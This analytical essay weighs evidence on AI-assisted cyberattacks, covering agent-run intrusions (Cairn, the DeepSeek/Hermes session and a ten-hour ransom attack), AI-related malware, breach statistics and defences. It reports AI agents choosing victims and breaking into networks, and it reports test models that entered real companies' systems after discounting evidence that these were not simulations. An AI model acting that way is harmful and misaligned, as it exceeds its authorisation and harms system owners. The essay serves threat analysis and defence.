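From October 2025 to April 2026, Unit 42 tracked a group spying on Linux servers belonging to governments and state-affiliated organizations. The attackers stole passwords, installed backdoors, and tried to copy databases and government mailboxes. They also planted false signs of an authorized security test, so that anyone who noticed the intrusion might take them for hired testers.

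The evidence for a large AI role is more ambiguous than the title of Porat and Fakterman's *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (2026) suggests. According to The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026), several of the attackers' scripts contained conversational notes explaining the code to whoever had asked for it. Unit 42 concluded that either someone had copied the code from a model's answer or an AI agent had deployed it. Copying would mean that a person used AI for individual steps, whereas an agent that deployed its own code may have been running much of the attack.

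One script searched email headers for messages about social media accounts and displayed the matches in a user-friendly format. This suggests a person was reading them, because an agent has little need for a tidy display. The evidence is weak because models often produce tidy output even when nobody needs it, but "steps on request" is the safest category for this case. The news headline's phrase "suspected AI-generated scripts" fits the evidence better than "AI-powered".

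### A ransom attack in under ten hours

The attack that Cruz and colleagues described in September 2026 is a clearer case of human supervision. The attacker entered a company's network through a publicly reachable interface, and an agent mapped the services inside. Other agents searched the company's code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. The attacker used them to reach the system that stored the company's master credentials, and then took keys to its cloud services. The agents passed information to one another in structured files and changed their plans as results came in.

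Near the end, the attacker began using the victim's own cloud AI service, so the company was paying for some of the attack's computing. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security failings. The attacker tried to hide a backdoor in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but a control on changes to those files blocked it.

Cruz and colleagues write that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but they describe a larger human role in the caption to their diagram: "The actor sets objectives and makes consequential decisions." They don't list those decisions. They also first mention the agents after the attacker had gained initial access, so a person may have done that step alone.

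The attacker told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that they had used frontier models and software built for attacks. That statement alone would be weak evidence of AI use, because extortionists benefit from seeming formidable. But the investigators also found calls to several AI agents running in parallel, files the agents had exchanged, and scripts they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated.

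Unit 42 estimated that human operators would have needed about two weeks, while Rubin told CyberScoop "at least 10 days". AI made the attack about eight times as fast if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, or about 34 times as fast if it means 14 days around the clock. The company hasn't said which it meant, and it had no matching human attack for comparison.

Ten hours is also not especially fast for a data theft. In one in five of Unit 42's cases from 2024, attackers needed less than an hour. This attack was unusual for how much of the company the attacker covered in that time, using more than 50 catalogued techniques. CyberScoop's earlier account mentioned 50 applications instead of techniques. The type of attack is also unclear. One version of Unit 42's article calls it a ransomware attack, while Cruz and colleagues call it a "ransom attack" in the other, and neither describes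 any software that locked the victim's files.

### Cairn and its operators

The GTG-1002 group had to build its own software for directing AI agents. A year later, attackers could download a similar program called Cairn, an open-source tool for penetration testing. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains that a user gives the program a target and an objective, and it coordinates agents that investigate the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in.

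Snorre, of the security company NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn control panels on the open internet that were probably in malicious use, and others that seemed to belong to legitimate testers. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported that at least three attackers had used the program for persistent access and financial theft.

Unit 42 published its own investigation of one Cairn campaign in November. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September 2026, and that Unit 42 found unauthorized access or data retrieval at ten of them. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small group was responsible.

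At a semiconductor company, the attackers created administrator accounts on a production system. Cairn's logs from a US teachers' union recorded access to more than a million member records, although Unit 42 couldn't establish that the attackers had copied all of them. At an industry standards organization, the attackers overwrote a live ballot document. Spies normally avoid drawing attention, so the overwrite may have been an AI agent's mistake.

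The operators chose the targets and goals, and sometimes supplied research they had already done. They could step in during an operation, but Cairn chose and carried out the steps. Operations lasted from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and nobody can watch an agent for 50 hours without a break. The operators therefore supervised the campaign, but probably much more loosely than those of GTG-1002, who were supposed to approve each phase.

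Ten of 19 targets is about 53%, compared with at most 13% for GTG-1002. This difference doesn't show that AI agents became four times as good at breaking in, because Unit 42 counted any unauthorized access or data retrieval and attributed the results to basic gaps such as weak or default passwords. There may also have been more than 19 targets. Unit 42 couldn't match every operation to an organization, so there is no success rate per operation.

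Amazon's investigators saw the failures of another Cairn user, who attacked universities in East Asia. According to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026), this operator entered internet addresses and asked for enough access to run commands. The agents planned the rest "without the operator choosing each next step", as Moses put it. In one attempt, Cairn took 148 actions over 16 hours without success. In another, it spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. But it also seems to have found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, even though the operator had only asked for access. Finding a zero-day normally takes considerable expertise.

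In August, the Israeli security company Dream disclosed an attack on a government that may have left slightly less to humans. Attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records in what Dream called a "near-autonomous attack", CyberScoop reported. Their software ran research sessions in which the AI looked up techniques suited to the government's systems. The operation then expanded to government suppliers and a nuclear safety agency, among others. If the AI chose those victims, it made a decision that Cairn's operators kept for themselves. Dream said "the attacker" expanded the operation, which could mean the person or the software.

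### An agent that chose its own targets

AI most clearly chose the targets in the DeepSeek campaign, which became known when the attacker's agent put its own files online. A Chinese-speaking attacker had connected the DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that let the model run commands and take orders through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 reconstructed one session, from 7 May 2026, and recovered only one human instruction, at the start.

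The agent began with a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 copies on the internet and identified one as vulnerable, but failed to break in because the owner hadn't turned on a setting the attack required. The agent decided the product wasn't worth more effort, so it compared ten families of software by how many copies were online and how serious their known flaws were, and picked a popular workflow automation program.

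There were 25,209 exposed copies of that program in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. These attacks also failed, because the method needed a web form that worked without a login and the forms the agent found were protected. It scanned more than 50 other systems and found no suitable form, and the recovered session ends there.

This was an attempt at the top level of the scale, since the agent chose the software, the victims and the method. Unit 42 called the process "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" and said it failed by a narrow margin, because less careful owners would have been vulnerable. That's a fair assessment of how the agent found targets, but it never got into a system, so the session can't show whether it could have spread through a network or recognized valuable data. The agent also chose the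 program and began looking for victims before it noticed that the attack required an open form, although this requirement was in the attack code it had already downloaded.

Unit 42 also wrote that the agent had done hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. But comparing ten products and checking the versions of 40 systems doesn't sound like hundreds of hours of work, especially with an ordinary scanning script.

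The attacker had more success by hand than with the AI agent. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems, all manually. Those 14 victims are about 3% of the more than 460 known targets in the whole campaign, automated and manual, although the attacker deleted a list of others before Unit 42 could read it. The most persistent manual effort was against a Malaysian government body. Over several days, the attacker adjusted the method and began hiding the connection. The attacker apparently used the agent to look for easy victims and handled the important target manually.

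Even the agent's exposure of the attacker's files began with an order a human sent over Telegram. Piazza told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks Unit 42 was seeing were "not very successful".

In Sysdig's JADEPUFFER case, a language model ran the technical side of a ransomware attack but mishandled the extortion. In *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Unit 42 senior manager Richard Emerson describes an agentic ransomware case that may be the same one. He says the agent worked throughout the attack but was not fully autonomous.

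### What does 17 times as fast mean?

In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) studied a group of intrusions from July to September 2026. They found that an AI agent could send an input every 1.4 seconds, compared with every 23.9 seconds for a person. The 1,600% headline came from this finding, which makes the agent about 17 times as fast.

An attack also includes waits that a faster attacker can't easily shorten, such as for a scan to finish, a large file to download or, sometimes, an employee to log in. If G is the time a human attacker spends between commands and W is all the other time, a human attack takes W + G, while an agent that sends the same commands one at a time takes W + G/17.

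Suppose a human attack lasts ten hours, with a total of four hours between commands and six hours of waiting. The agent cuts the four hours to about 14 minutes, but the attack still takes more than six hours, which is only 1.6 times as fast. If nine of the ten hours fall between commands, the agent finishes in about an hour and a half, or 6.5 times as fast.

However, agents don't necessarily send the same commands as people. An agent that makes many pointless attempts may lose most of its speed advantage, as Cairn did with its 30,000 username and password combinations. Several agents working in parallel can speed up an attack by more than a factor of 17, because their waiting times overlap. That could explain some of the time saved in the ten-hour ransom attack.

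The session with about 800 commands averaged ten seconds per command, so The Jerusalem Post was wrong to treat 1.4 seconds as the average pace of a whole session. Both figures can be right if the agent worked in quick bursts and then waited for results. We can't compare the ten-second average directly with the human figure of 23.9 seconds, because that is a median and long pauses would raise the human average too.

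The agents examined failures, changed their approach and tried again without waiting for instructions. They also wrote new code for the systems they encountered, including code to map parts of one victim's payment infrastructure. Most of the attackers' prompts were simple, but the attackers edited them as the intrusions developed, and The Jerusalem Post reports that people were still driving most of the attacks.

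### Malware that uses AI

An agent usually directs an attack from the attacker's side. Malware that consults a language model could instead make decisions on the victim's computer, even after the attacker has stopped paying attention, but there is little sign of this outside research.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, defined broadly enough to include both ransomware run by language models and cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in their filenames. Only 12 of the samples had appeared on customers' computers. The other 97% were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files companies had used to test their defenses, and ordinary malware posing as AI products.

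Judging by Unit 42's descriptions, none of the 12 samples used AI to make decisions while running. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think someone wrote partly with a language model. The developer compiled all seven within six days, which suggests that AI sped up the programming. The most widespread sample posed as a recipe finder and reached more than 50 organizations. Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". On the scale, this use of AI is mostly a step on request, because a person asks for code and then uses it like any other malware.

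Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarizes a study in which Unit 42 examined two malware samples that called an AI model. One stole information, and its AI features didn't work. The other used a model to judge whether a computer was safe to infect before installing the rest of the malware. The model made a real decision, but a small one compared with running an intrusion.

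The August survey is less current than its title implies, because its records from customers' computers and networks end in June 2025. They can't show what malware did in 2026. Unit 42 also searched for exact file fingerprints. If an AI rewrote a piece of malware for each victim, every copy would have a new fingerprint, and the search would miss them. Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, but the company could only count samples it already knew about.

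### Break-ins during AI companies' tests

Some of the break-ins in 2026 had no human attacker. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

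These incidents are good evidence that AI models can break into real systems, not just ones built for tests. They are much weaker evidence about crime, because the companies' staff had given the models a hacking task, tools and plenty of computing power, and nobody was trying to sell the data or avoid arrest. Criminals would have to do all of this themselves, and the incidents don't show how many could.

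### What people kept for themselves

The table compares the main cases by who made which decisions.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who chose the steps | Human control during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | People | AI within each phase | Approval between phases | Up to four successes from about 30 targets |
| Linux espionage, October 2025 to April 2026 | Probably people | Unclear | Unclear | Stolen passwords; attempts to take databases and mailboxes |
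| DeepSeek session, May 2026 | AI | AI | None recovered after the first instruction | No successful break-in |
| Ten-hour ransom attack, by August 2026 | Probably a person | Mostly AI | Consequential decisions | Master credentials and cloud keys taken |
| Unit 42's Cairn case, August to September 2026 | People | AI | Optional | Access or data at 10 of at least 19 organizations |

People set the goal and, in nearly every successful case, chose the target. They also did supporting work, such as getting access to models, renting servers and setting up the software. After the intrusion, someone had to decide how to use the stolen data. Agents can help with this, as Claude did when it sorted stolen records by intelligence value for GTG-1002. But there is no well-documented case in which an agent chose a victim, broke in and profited without a person taking over at some point.

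The human share of the work shrank in the most automated attacks. In September 2025, GTG-1002's operators had to approve the move from one phase to the next. By August 2026, Cairn's operators could enter a target and leave the agents to work for hours. This mainly reduced supervision during the attack, but it also let one person pursue more victims at once. Two campaigns by different attackers aren't enough to show a trend, but the free software and better models would both tend to reduce the human share.

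The typical AI-assisted attack seems to have changed less. In August, DeGrippo told CyberScoop that fully agentic attacks were not far away, "but right now it's piece by piece by piece". Three months later, Unit 42's researchers still described attackers who edited prompts during the intrusion.

If "fully AI-driven" meant that people made no decisions, the January claim was therefore wrong about the attack it cited. It was more accurate about the attacks of that autumn, in which people often decided little beyond the target and the goal.

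Those decisions may also be the last that some attackers give up. A spy who wants one ministry's email can't let an AI agent choose the victim, but an extortionist who will take money from anyone can. In the DeepSeek session, an agent already did this, although badly. If AI begins to run whole attacks successfully, the first victims will probably be those who have left their systems poorly secured.

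## Have attacks as a whole changed?

The January claim of a new era is about attacks in general, and even a successful attack run entirely by AI would be only one case. In 2026, several organizations published statistics on hundreds or thousands of incidents. They found some real changes, but most of their data predates Unit 42's claim.

Unit 42's own data mostly predates the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The incident report that Palo Alto Networks published on 17 February draws on more than 750 cases in over 50 countries, which Unit 42 handled between 1 October 2024 and 30 September 2025. If the campaign began a new era of attacks, the report covers only about two weeks of it.

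### What the 72 minutes describes

The fastest quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration within 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. The median intrusion took two days, about the same as the company reported for the previous year. The share of intrusions that took less than an hour rose from 19% to 22%.

The fourfold increase in speed depends on a small share of the cases. In 2024, 19% of intrusions took less than an hour, so at least 19% took less than 72 minutes. In 2025 the share under 72 minutes was 25%, an increase of at most six percentage points. Only about 6% of intrusions in 2024 took between one hour and 285 minutes, so a small increase in fast attacks was enough to move the cutoff for the fastest quarter from 285 minutes to 72.

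The rise from 19% to 22% could even be due to chance. Unit 42 handled about 500 cases in 2024 and 750 in the later period. If it had known the exfiltration time in every case, the three-point difference would be about 1.3 standard errors, short of the two or so that researchers usually look for. Many cases involved no data theft, so the real samples were smaller and the difference is even less certain.

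Unit 42's clients also seem to have been larger in 2025 than in 2024. The median ransom demand rose from $1.25 million to $1.5 million, while demands fell from 2% of the victim's estimated annual revenue to 0.55%. Dividing the median demand by that percentage suggests that a typical victim had revenue of about $63 million in 2024 and $273 million in 2025. The same calculation for ransoms paid gives about $45 million and $192 million. Dividing one median by another is crude, but both results suggest that the later victims were about four times as large.

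Unit 42 suggested that gangs may be asking for a smaller percentage so that more victims pay, but that wouldn't explain why the demands grew in dollars. The company acknowledges a trend toward larger clients and says it emphasized cases that reveal emerging trends. The two years are therefore not directly comparable, though it's hard to know whether larger victims make the attacks look faster or slower.

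The identity figure is better evidence of continuity than of change, because stealing a password and logging in is an old method. Identity weaknesses played a material part in 89% of the investigations, but by a stricter standard in the same report, they were a determining factor in just over half. Phishing and software flaws were each the starting point of 22% of the intrusions. Both have been among the most common ways in for five years, and Unit 42 called the overall pattern stable.

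### Did AI make the attacks faster?

Unit 42 inferred that AI has made attacks faster. The report cites the company's 25-minute simulated attack, then presents the 72-minute figure as real-world data reflecting the same acceleration. It doesn't give the number of cases in which attackers used AI, or compare the speed of attacks with and without AI.

The examples are weak evidence too. In one ransomware case, investigators recovered scripts with unusually thorough comments and several variants made from a template. In an extortion case, the criminals' replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and timing. Unit 42 fairly described both as consistent with AI assistance, but a well-organized gang with good templates could have left the same traces.

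As one example of faster attacks, Unit 42 says that attackers start scanning for a newly announced software flaw within 15 minutes. It had already published the same figure in its 2022 incident report, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Some of the speed also has a good explanation that doesn't involve AI. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measured how long the criminals who first enter a network take to pass it to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median delay fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's preferred tools during the initial break-in, so the second group can begin as soon as it connects.

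An eight-hour wait is more than twice as long as the reduction in time for the fastest quarter of Unit 42's intrusions. Mandiant's comparison starts in 2022, so we don't know how much of the fall in waiting time came between 2024 and 2025, and many intrusions involve no second group. But closer cooperation between criminals could explain a good part of the acceleration that Palo Alto Networks' press release attributed to AI.

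Unit 42's report says in one passage that attackers moved to "routine operational use" of AI in 2025, and in another that they are still early in adopting it. Both could be true if many attackers use AI for small tasks and few use it for anything larger, which is also the pattern among the accounts that Anthropic banned.

### Rubin, Piazza and DeGrippo

Unit 42's staff have drawn quite different conclusions about how much AI has changed attacks. Rubin wrote in his foreword to the February report that most breaches still follow familiar paths and that "security is solvable". In the press release the same day, Palo Alto Networks quoted him as saying that attackers were "utilizing autonomous AI agents" as they targeted credentials. He had the same evidence for both, so the difference in tone is probably partly due to the audience.

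Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, was more cautious a few months later. In the article co-written by an intern, available by July, Unit 42 reported his view that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organizations to redesign their defenses. He had seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. He thought demand for stories about AI's impact made these attacks look more common than they were, and that they had not yet done major damage. But he also said attackers were using AI to lower the barrier to entry, and that his assessment was likely to change as more of them adopted it.

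At a press briefing in New York on 26 August, Rubin called the change a "generational shift". He argued that frontier models had upset a period of relative balance between attackers and defenders (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power from defenders to attackers*). At the same event, DeGrippo made her statement about lone attackers reaching the level of states.

New evidence explains some of this difference. Rubin cited one new case, the ten-hour ransom attack, which Unit 42 was still investigating. He also cited the company's tests of frontier models, but some of that testing was older. Palo Alto Networks had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for early access to its Mythos model, in April. By May the company was warning that attackers would begin exploiting flaws at unprecedented speed within three to five months, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Piazza's colleagues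 therefore probably had many of the test results when he gave his interview.

I think the better explanation would be that they were answering different questions.

Piazza was describing what attackers had done in cases Unit 42 had seen. Rubin was mostly describing what the newest models would let attackers do, and whether organizations were ready. DeGrippo's statement applied only if a lone attacker had AI as capable as the models in the company's tests, and at the same briefing she said that attackers were still using AI piece by piece. In August or later, Piazza told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks Unit 42 saw were not very successful, which also suggests that the company's cases did not yet match its forecasts.

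The audience may also have mattered. Piazza spoke to an intern for an article aimed partly at students, while Rubin and DeGrippo spoke to reporters on behalf of a company that sells protection against the threat they described. But Piazza works for the same company, and his caution is more credible because it did nothing to help sales. The company's cases can hardly have shown a new era in January if Unit 42's head of threat intelligence research saw no meaningful shift in capabilities months later.

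### What other organizations counted

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers far more incidents than Unit 42 can. The telecommunications company combined data from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers, police forces and incident response firms, on more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. This was the most breaches it had ever examined, but the record is poor evidence that attacks increased, because Verizon had also added contributors and collected more data from public extortion campaigns, which partly explains the rise.

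The shares are more useful. Exploiting software flaws became the most common way into a network, rising from 20% of breaches to 31%. AI may have helped attackers find and exploit flaws, but they could also have broken into more networks this way without getting any better at it, because defenders were falling behind. In Verizon's data, organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median organization had 16 such flaws to repair, up from 11.

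Phishing allows a rough test of AI's effect. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 of the accounts it had banned, and phishing made up 44% of the initial-access methods those users sought help with. Yet phishing stayed at 16% of breaches, and Mandiant found that email phishing fell from 14% to 6% of its cases. Unit 42 wrote that AI was helping phishing campaigns succeed more often. That could be true even with a stable share if other attacks grew at the same rate, but if AI had made phishing much more effective than other methods, its share should have risen.

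Verizon also checked whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. For the typical technique they asked AI about, at least 55 known malware or hacking programs already did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a rare technique. This is evidence against a fundamental change in methods, but much weaker evidence about skill, because beginners need help with the techniques that experienced attackers find routine. Verizon concluded that AI was enabling less sophisticated attackers to use known techniques.

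Like Palo Alto Networks, Verizon used stronger language in its publicity than in its report. The report summarizes how defenders should respond as "Refinement, not revolution". In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon said that AI was "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry", though it acknowledged that its data predated the latest models.

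The median ransom payment rose from $267,500 to $500,000 in Unit 42's cases but fell from $150,000 to $139,875 in Verizon's. Whether extortion appears to be becoming more or less lucrative therefore depends on which company's cases are counted.

Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on cases in 2025, and Kutscher wrote that the company did not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches. The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. The median time before a victim discovered an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because Mandiant handled many espionage cases and North Korean employment frauds, in which intruders try to stay hidden for months. This doesn't contradict Unit 42's finding about speed, since an intruder can steal data in an hour and remain unnoticed for weeks.

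Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% of the groups its investigators observed. If AI had brought many new criminals into the cases Mandiant handles, that share should have risen. But a beginner who attacks small businesses would rarely appear in those cases, because few small businesses can afford to hire Mandiant.

Britain's NCSC has no product to sell, though it does want organizations to spend more on security. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, the technology news site DIGIT reported, and classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89. It had handled 430 incidents the year before. The agency's figures could therefore support a headline about attacks more than doubling or one about no change.

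The rate of serious incidents then stayed at about four a week into 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency now traced most of them to hostile governments, not criminals. The January claim would predict the opposite, but a count of nationally significant incidents leaves out most of what low-skilled criminals do.

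In November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He said the reason was that AI could find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale, not that it had invented new ways to attack. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) added that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were discovering. The agency also reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks that month. Both can be true if attackers who were already active have started using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

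| Source | Period covered | Good evidence on | Poor evidence on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | October 2024 to September 2025 | What intruders did inside a network, and how fast | Who the intruders were and whether they used AI |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | Common methods across many kinds of victim | Changes in the total number of attacks |
| Mandiant | January to December 2025 | Espionage and other sophisticated intrusions | Beginners who attack small organizations |
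| NCSC figures in DIGIT | September 2024 to August 2025 | Serious incidents in Britain | Ordinary crime |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | What attackers asked an AI model to do | Whether the attacks succeeded |

Only the last of these data sets extends past January 2026, and only by about two months. The FortiGate campaign, the 14 companies in the OALABS case and the Cairn intrusions will mostly appear in reports published in 2027.

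### Why more attacks wouldn't prove a lower skill barrier

Those reports may well show an increase. The number of break-ins that organizations report depends on how many attackers there are, how many targets each one tries, how often they succeed and how many victims report it. In an invented example, 1,000 attackers each try ten targets and succeed 5% of the time, which makes 500 break-ins. If 40% of the victims report them, 200 become known.

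The known total could double to 400 without any new attackers. It would double if each attacker tried 20 targets, which an experienced criminal with an AI agent could easily do. It would also double if defenders became careless enough for 10% of attacks to succeed, or if a new law led 80% of victims to report attacks.

The barrier could also fall without much effect on the total number of known break-ins. If AI brought in another 1,000 attackers who tried as many targets as the existing 1,000 but succeeded only 0.5% of the time, the number of attackers would double, while known break-ins would rise from 200 to 220. A national agency might mistake that increase for ordinary variation.

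Counting new attackers would be more direct, but investigators usually recognize attackers by their tools, servers and habits. AI makes it easy to change the tools, so one person could look like several. When police arrest someone, they can find out the person's training and criminal history. However, arrests often come years after the crime, and careless attackers are more likely to be caught.

Records seized from criminal services avoid some of these problems because they include people who failed, such as the many LockBit affiliates who apparently never received a ransom. If police seized a similar service in 2027 and found that a much larger share of newcomers had received one, that would be good evidence of a lower barrier, provided the service hadn't become more selective about whom it admitted.

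Another possible measure is the share of attackers who use only AI-written tools. This would have been more informative a few years ago, before skilled programmers had AI write much of their code too. A rising share now could mean that criminals have adopted the same practice. Investigators would also need evidence that the attackers couldn't have written or repaired the tools themselves, such as their conversations with the model.

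Anthropic has those conversations, and its study of banned accounts comes closest to measuring the barrier. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. They wrote that the rise came "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled". They also reported that more low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live operations as well as preparation.

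Better detection may have contributed to the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, though not impossible, since Anthropic was improving its detection of these users. Fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in Verizon's analysis were rated high or critical, so the increase was mostly from low risk to medium.

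A better measure than a risk score would be the number of low-skilled users who broke into a real network in each six-month period, with the same detection rules applied to the whole record. AI developers can judge users' skill from their requests, and incident responders can often confirm break-ins, but the two groups would have to match their records to produce the number. The count would still miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

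## What were defenders advised to do, and would it work?

We don't have the January text, so we can't tell what, if anything, Unit 42 recommended alongside its claim. Palo Alto Networks published defensive advice in December 2025 and in February and April 2026. The goals in that advice became more ambitious over those months, but the measures with the best evidence behind them are mostly old and cheap.

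### Three sets of advice

On 5 December 2025, Nichols and Heartfield drew four principles from the GTG-1002 campaign:

- Detection has to be precise, because false alarms do more damage when software acts on them at machine speed.
- Organizations should protect their own AI systems, which attackers could take over and misuse.
- Security software should link scattered events, since GTG-1002 had split its attack into small requests that looked harmless one by one.
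- SOCs should use AI agents for 90% of their work on sorting alerts, investigating, repairing damage and searching for intruders.

The last two principles don't follow very well from the case. Splitting up the requests hid the attack from Anthropic, which saw what the operators asked Claude to do. A victim would have seen scans and logins on its own network, which is a different detection problem. The 90% target copies the attacker's estimated use of AI, but that figure isn't evidence of which defensive tasks AI does well.

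Palo Alto Networks' incident report of 17 February 2026 gives longer and more conventional advice. It recommends collecting security records from every system in one place, deciding in advance which emergency actions software may take, and testing defenses continuously. It also recommends removing unneeded permissions, checking software before release, and repairing the exposed flaws that attackers are already using. Much of this comes under "zero trust", which means checking each request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. The company admits that full zero trust is complex to achieve but says even small gains help.

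On 17 April, Klarich went further, advising organizations to search their own code and systems with the latest AI models before attackers do, to put protection on every machine, and to detect and respond to attacks within "low single-digit minutes". He also urged them to automate patching, because AI will uncover many more flaws and attackers can use each published patch to find the flaw it fixes. He exaggerated in saying that "mostly protected" organizations are effectively unprotected, since the FortiGate attacker gave up on several targets whose defenses were good but surely not perfect.

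### Would the measures have stopped the known attacks?

Strong authentication requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. It interrupts initial access and would probably have stopped most of the FortiGate break-ins, which relied on guessed passwords. Owners could also have taken the devices' management pages off the public internet, leaving the attacker nowhere to try the passwords. Both measures would have closed some of the gaps in Unit 42's Cairn case, where weak and default passwords helped the attackers.

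Requiring a second proof of identity doesn't help much when the stolen password belongs to a program, because a program can't answer a prompt on a phone. In the ten-hour ransom attack, agents found passwords and access tokens that programmers had left in the company's code. The company would have needed to keep them out of the code, replace them often and limit what each one gave access to.

Patching fixes known flaws, so it interrupts initial access and some lateral movement. The FortiGate attacker's own notes include patched services among the reasons for failure. But a patch can't protect against a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, such as the one Cairn apparently found while attacking universities. It's also unclear whether patching would have stopped GTG-1002. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude exploited a flaw that let an outsider send requests through a victim's server,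 but Anthropic didn't say whether a patch was available.

Limiting what each account can access reduces what an intruder can do with a stolen one. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 cloud accounts belonging to people and programs and found that 99% had excessive permissions, including some that nobody had used for at least 60 days. Tighter permissions would have reduced the number of systems GTG-1002 could reach with the credentials that Claude tested for it, though a stolen administrator account would still have given access to many.

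Network separation puts barriers between parts of a network, so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. In Anthropic's example, the victim could have restricted which internal systems the vulnerable server could contact. At the Monterrey water utility, a password was the only barrier between the attackers and the control equipment, and better separation might have removed that route. AWS also advised organizations to isolate their backup servers and keep copies that even an administrator can't alter.

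One restriction clearly stopped an AI agent from adding a backdoor during the ten-hour attack. Cruz and colleagues identify it as branch protection, a set of rules that prevents people and programs from changing the main copy of the code unless they meet certain conditions. Common code-hosting services include this feature. The attacker still took the master credentials, so branch protection limited the damage but didn't prevent the breach.

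Monitoring can interrupt an attack at any stage after the attacker makes contact, but looking for known malicious files won't catch much when attackers use ordinary testing tools. AWS therefore recommended watching for unusual behavior, such as logins from unexpected countries or someone copying the company's whole password directory. Monitoring may also detect the agents themselves. Dekel and Fakterman found that agents left distinct traces, and Cruz and colleagues listed signs including bursts of requests, many simultaneous logins, and the structured notes that agents write for one another. Attackers can tell an agent to slow down or delete its notes, but slowing down loses some of the advantage of using one.

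Ordinary behavioral detection also caught the AI-written malware in Unit 42's August survey, by the same mechanisms as other malware.

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | Attack used as a check | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity | Initial access | FortiGate | Probably decisive in most cases |
| Management pages off the internet | Initial access | FortiGate | Yes |
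| Patching | Initial access, lateral movement | FortiGate; Cairn at universities | Yes against known flaws; no against the unknown one |
| No passwords or keys in code | Credential theft | Ten-hour ransom attack | Would have removed the route the agents used |
| Limits on access | Lateral movement, exfiltration | GTG-1002 | Would have reduced the damage |
| Network separation | Lateral movement | GTG-1002; Monterrey | Probably |
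| Automatic containment | Lateral movement, exfiltration | Ten-hour ransom attack | Only if something had raised an alarm |

### A thousand false alarms

Automatic containment means software cuts off a machine or account without waiting for a person. Whether this is wise depends mostly on how often the software is wrong.

Suppose an organization's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even at those rates, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day for about ten real ones. The table shows what happens as the false-alarm rate falls, assuming an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm.

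| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | About 10 | About 100 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | About 10 | About 10 | 50% | 3.3 hours |

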